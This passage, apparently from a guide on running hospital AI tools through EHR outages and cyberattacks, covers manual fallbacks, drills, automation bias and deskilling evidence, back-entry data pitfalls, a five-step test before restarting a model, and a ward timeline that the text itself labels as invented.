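| Checked doses and drug interactions | Pharmacist or a second clinician | A printed list of the most dangerous interactions and a repeat of each calculation |
| Highlighted critical laboratory results | Laboratory staff | A phone call to the clinician |
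| Sent heart-monitor readings to a central station | Nurses at the bedside | Staff in high-risk rooms, or high-risk patients together in one area |
| Put urgent scans at the top of the queue | The doctor who requests the scan | "Urgent" on the paper request and a call to the radiologist |
| Summarised the record | The outgoing nurse or doctor | A spoken handover with the paper notes |

CRICO's *EHR Downtime* likewise recommends a spoken handover whenever paper forms change hands, and asks colleagues to check each other's orders and calculations.

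If a nurse needs two minutes to calculate and record an early warning score, scoring 24 patients every four hours takes almost five hours of nursing time a day, on top of handwritten charts, phone calls and slower drug rounds. Hospitals can find some of the staff by creating a labour pool of employees whose normal work has stopped. Even a large pool doesn't necessarily relieve the nurses, because a scheduler can carry blood samples but can't judge a heart tracing.

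A cyberattack on Johnson Memorial Health in Indiana stopped its fetal monitors from sending notifications to the nursing station, so the hospital put a nurse in every labour and delivery room. This closed the monitoring gap alleged in the Springhill lawsuit, but staff had to work longer hours.

### Errors during downtime and the value of drills

The Joint Commission describes a case in which lost decision support may have harmed a patient. The patient, who had a blood clot in a deep vein, arrived during an EHR outage and received blood thinners. When staff started warfarin, no alert warned them that the patient was already taking a drug that strengthens its effect. Laboratory results were also slow, and the patient developed bleeding in the gut.

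The Joint Commission considers it clear that the missing drug-interaction alert caused harm. That is plausible, but warfarin can cause bleeding even when every alert works, and the slow results alone might have delayed a dose change. The hospital's pharmacy responded by introducing closer manual monitoring of high-risk drugs during downtime. Although the drug-interaction check follows fixed rules, the same response would suit a prediction model.

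*Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen, Fong and colleagues, 2018), a broader study, suggests that written procedures often fail in practice. It analysed 76 reports of safety problems during downtime, of which 37 involved laboratory orders and results and 11 involved drugs. In 35 reports, staff had not followed a downtime procedure or did not have one, and only 21 described a procedure that staff carried out successfully. The study can't measure how often downtime causes errors, because it includes only problems that someone noticed and reported. The number of laboratory problems does suggest that hospitals should practise handling laboratory results first. Those results are also important inputs for many models.

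Within an hour of a ransomware attack, Princeton Community Hospital in West Virginia had activated its response plan and switched to paper orders. It diverted emergency cases but carried on with operations, except for a few patients whose allergy records it couldn't open. Its computers began running again after 36 hours. The Joint Commission credits the hospital's planning, though one case isn't enough to tell how much of the outcome was due to preparation and how much to the attack being manageable.

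Enthusiasm for drills is stronger than the evidence that drills themselves reduce harm. But they cost little compared with an outage, and they can reveal simple problems such as a forgotten password. The toolkit includes a drill for a ward's daily meeting. Staff imagine that every workstation has frozen, then discuss where the forms are, which other equipment to check and what would change after 12 hours.

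Hospitals could add an AI version by hiding a model's scores on one ward for an hour while a clinician elsewhere watches for alerts. The results to record would be:

- how long it takes until every nurse on the ward knows that monitoring is off
- how many patients have a complete handwritten score by the end of the hour
- how many screens, phones or printed lists still show an old AI score

### Automation bias and loss of skill

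Automation bias can make a drill look easier than a real outage. *The Medical AI Safety Checklist Clinicians Need*, a CED Clinic blog post, cites a systematic review which found that the bias can affect experienced users as well as novices and may worsen under a high workload. An outage increases everyone's workload, so tired staff may put too much trust in the last printed score, or in the first new score after the model returns.

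Staff may also lose the skill to work without AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find polyps in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

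Experienced doctors had therefore apparently become worse at working alone within a few months. If the effect is real, it matters more for downtime than for ordinary operation, because an outage takes away the AI from people who have come to rely on it. There are several replies:

1. **Something else may have changed.** The study was observational, and the patients who had colonoscopies without AI may have been different in the second period. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex, but other differences could matter.

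2. **The doctors may have been busier.** They also did 734 procedures with AI in the second period, so the total rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors could miss more adenomas without having lost any skill.

3. **Detection was also lower with AI.** Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the AI-assisted procedures, below the 28.4% they had achieved before without help. AI normally increases detection, so this supports the idea that the patients or the workload had changed. It doesn't rule out a loss of skill, which could lower both figures.

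4. **Colonoscopy is an unusual skill.** It involves searching moving images for small growths. A nurse who has a sepsis model still takes vital signs and talks to patients, so the relevant skills may fade more slowly.

The first three replies make the size of the effect doubtful, and the fourth limits how far it applies to hospital wards, but none shows that skills are safe. Hospitals can have staff practice without AI before the question is settled, because that practice is useful for downtime in any case. According to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*, the Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York requires staff to be able to do a task without AI before they use AI for it.

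That rule ensures that people start with the skill, but they also need practice to keep it. Planned maintenance is a good time for this, since the systems will be unavailable anyway. The New York toolkit suggests training in skills that staff may rarely use, such as taking blood pressure with a stethoscope and reading a heart monitor directly.

### Back-entry and what it does to the data

Systems return in stages, so the laboratory feed may resume days after the EHR, while the results from the outage are still on paper. Staff then have to decide whether to type each document's values into the record, scan it as an image or leave it in a filing cabinet. ONC recommends entering information such as orders as coded data and scanning documents that staff don't otherwise enter.

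A doctor can open a scanned paper record and read a lactate of 4, but a prediction model that reads only the laboratory table will still have no lactate value. Because the record looks complete to the person checking it, the hospital has to check the model's inputs before it declares back-entry finished.

Typed values can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Staff may enter the time of typing instead of the time of measurement, which is why the toolkit tells them to record the date of service. Handwritten readings may also be rounded, which can matter if the model has a sharp cut-off. The teaching model counts a pulse above 110 as fast and a systolic blood pressure below 100 as low. If a nurse writes a pulse of 112 as 110 and a pressure of 98 as 100, the teaching patient no longer meets either condition. The estimated risk falls from 50% to 12%, as it did with frozen vital signs, and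 the alert disappears, even though a doctor would hardly notice the difference between the two sets of readings.

The order of back-entry also creates a pattern in the missing data. The toolkit recommends starting with the sickest patients and those with long stays. This is right for their care, but for a few days a missing result will partly reflect a patient's low priority for back-entry. A model could treat these gaps like ordinary ones, which have a different cause.

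### A return test

After restarting a model's server, the hospital runs the five-step test below before using the model again. If any step fails, staff go back to investigating the cause.

1. **Confirm each feed.** The security team approves the source system, and staff check that no old messages are waiting in the interface. They then send an artificial result through each connection and confirm that it reaches the model with the right patient, unit and time. Until a feed passes, the assume-compromise rule still applies to it.

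2. **Compare recent inputs with the source.** Staff choose random values from the model's inputs and check them against the analyser, the monitor or the original paper. If a sample of *n* values contains no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below *e* when

   n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e)

This requires 59 values to rule out an error rate of 5%, and 299 to rule out 1%. Faults often affect a single analyser or ward, so each important source needs its own sample.

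3. **Wait for enough history.** A model that uses the highest heart rate of the past 24 hours needs 24 hours of reliable readings. One that uses previous drugs or diagnoses needs the back-entered records too, which may arrive later than the EHR itself, as Ascension warned.

4. **Run the model unseen.** The model calculates scores from live data, but ward staff don't see them. The hospital compares the number of alerts with the usual number, and clinicians review patients whose scores don't match their condition. A named clinician must watch the hidden alerts, because some will be for patients who need help immediately.

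5. **Release it unit by unit.** The first ward should be one with complete data and staff who know that the model is returning. Its screens show when monitoring resumed and which information is still missing. The hospital adds more wards if the alert rate stays normal and nobody finds a new fault.

The unseen run should cover the whole hospital, even if only one ward will get the model first. If the hospital normally has 20 alerts a day, it should have 40 in two days, with a standard deviation of about 6, so a fault that halves the number would be obvious. But a ward that normally has one alert a day has a 14% chance of having none in two days, even if everything works.

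The clinical review is necessary because a normal count doesn't prove that the right patients have alerts. An unusual count may have a harmless cause, such as a change in the patient mix.

Hospitals already use parts of this test. Like the Stanford models in *DEPLOYR*, UCHealth's agents can start in what a UCHealth doctor, quoted by Awesome Capital, calls a "shadow-like mode" until they have proved accurate. No published account appears to describe a hospital using all five steps to bring a model back after an attack.

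### Labelling data from the outage

Data from the outage will stay in the hospital's database long after the model is switched back on. If the records are not labeled, a developer who downloads them years later may assume they are ordinary. The label should show when each feed was down, whether a value came from paper or a device, when staff measured and entered it, and whether the model was running.

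The first reason the label matters is that it affects performance figures. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with sepsis a year, spread evenly, and its working model alerts for 80% of them. A four-week outage would affect about 77 of the 1,000 patients.

| How the hospital counts the 77 patients | Share of sepsis patients with an alert |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 80% |
| Counts them as missed | 74% |
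| Runs the model afterwards on back-entered data and counts those alerts | Up to about 80% |

The first figure measures the model, and the second measures the protection patients actually had. Both are useful if the report labels them clearly. The third is misleading because it includes alerts that nobody could have received at the time.

Retraining a model on records from an outage as if they were normal may teach it patterns that will not recur until the next attack. During an outage, missing tests lose their usual meaning, treatment is slower and more patients may die. Developers could leave the period out, which is the simplest choice for a short outage, or keep it, label it and use the label as the feed-status input described earlier. Both options require a record of when the outage began and ended.

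### One ward from the first hour to restoration

This example timeline covers a 24-bed medical ward with a sepsis model that updates every 15 minutes and a language-model assistant that summarises records. The hospital and all the events are invented.

| Time | Feeds and software | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 02:10 | The laboratory link fails. | Nobody notices. |
| 02:20 | The monitoring software detects that no ward has received a result for ten minutes. The sepsis model abstains, and a notice replaces its scores. | The IT lead on call phones the laboratory, which is still producing results. |
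| 02:30 | The assistant reports laboratory results as unavailable. | The charge nurse writes "no sepsis alerts since 02:10" on the ward's whiteboard and asks the laboratory to phone urgent results through. |
| 02:40 | A ransom note appears on a computer in another department. | The IT lead sets the incident flag for every feed, which switches off all the hospital's AI tools. |
| 03:00 | The hospital shuts down its network. | The nursing supervisor declares downtime. Nurses open the downtime cart and print the patient list from the read-only copy, marking it "data to 02:00". |
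| 03:15 | No clinical AI is running. | Three nurses take vital signs from all 24 patients, which takes 40 minutes at five minutes each. Two patients score 5 or more, and a doctor examines them. |
| 04:10 | The analyser works, but its results stay in the laboratory. | A runner takes blood from one of the two patients to the laboratory. A technician phones back a lactate of 4.1, and the doctor treats the patient for sepsis. |
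| 07:00 | No change. | The day shift has an extra nurse, a runner and a pharmacist on the ward. Each handover includes a reminder that nobody is receiving AI alerts. |
| Day 12 | The EHR and the vital-signs feed return. The model stays off. | Staff start back-entry with the sickest patients. |
| Day 14 | The laboratory feed returns. | Two of the first 59 results that staff check have the wrong unit, both from one analyser. IT corrects the interface, and a new sample has no errors. |
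| Days 16–17 | The model runs unseen across the hospital and produces 37 alerts, close to the expected 40. | A doctor reviews every hidden alert and finds one patient who needs treatment. |
| Day 18 | The model returns on this ward, with a notice that some records from days 1–12 are still on paper. | The clinical and technical leads approve the release. Nurses continue paper scores for one more day and compare them with the model. |
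| Day 25 | The last ward gets the model back. | The hospital labels the outage data and reviews what went wrong. |

The model comes back on in this ward six days after the EHR, and some clinicians would probably object to the delay. A hospital with a validated vital-signs model could shorten the delay by starting the same test on that model on day 12, while the laboratory feed was still down. Without that fallback, nurses would have to keep calculating scores by hand for those six days, so the extra staff should stay until the model is back.
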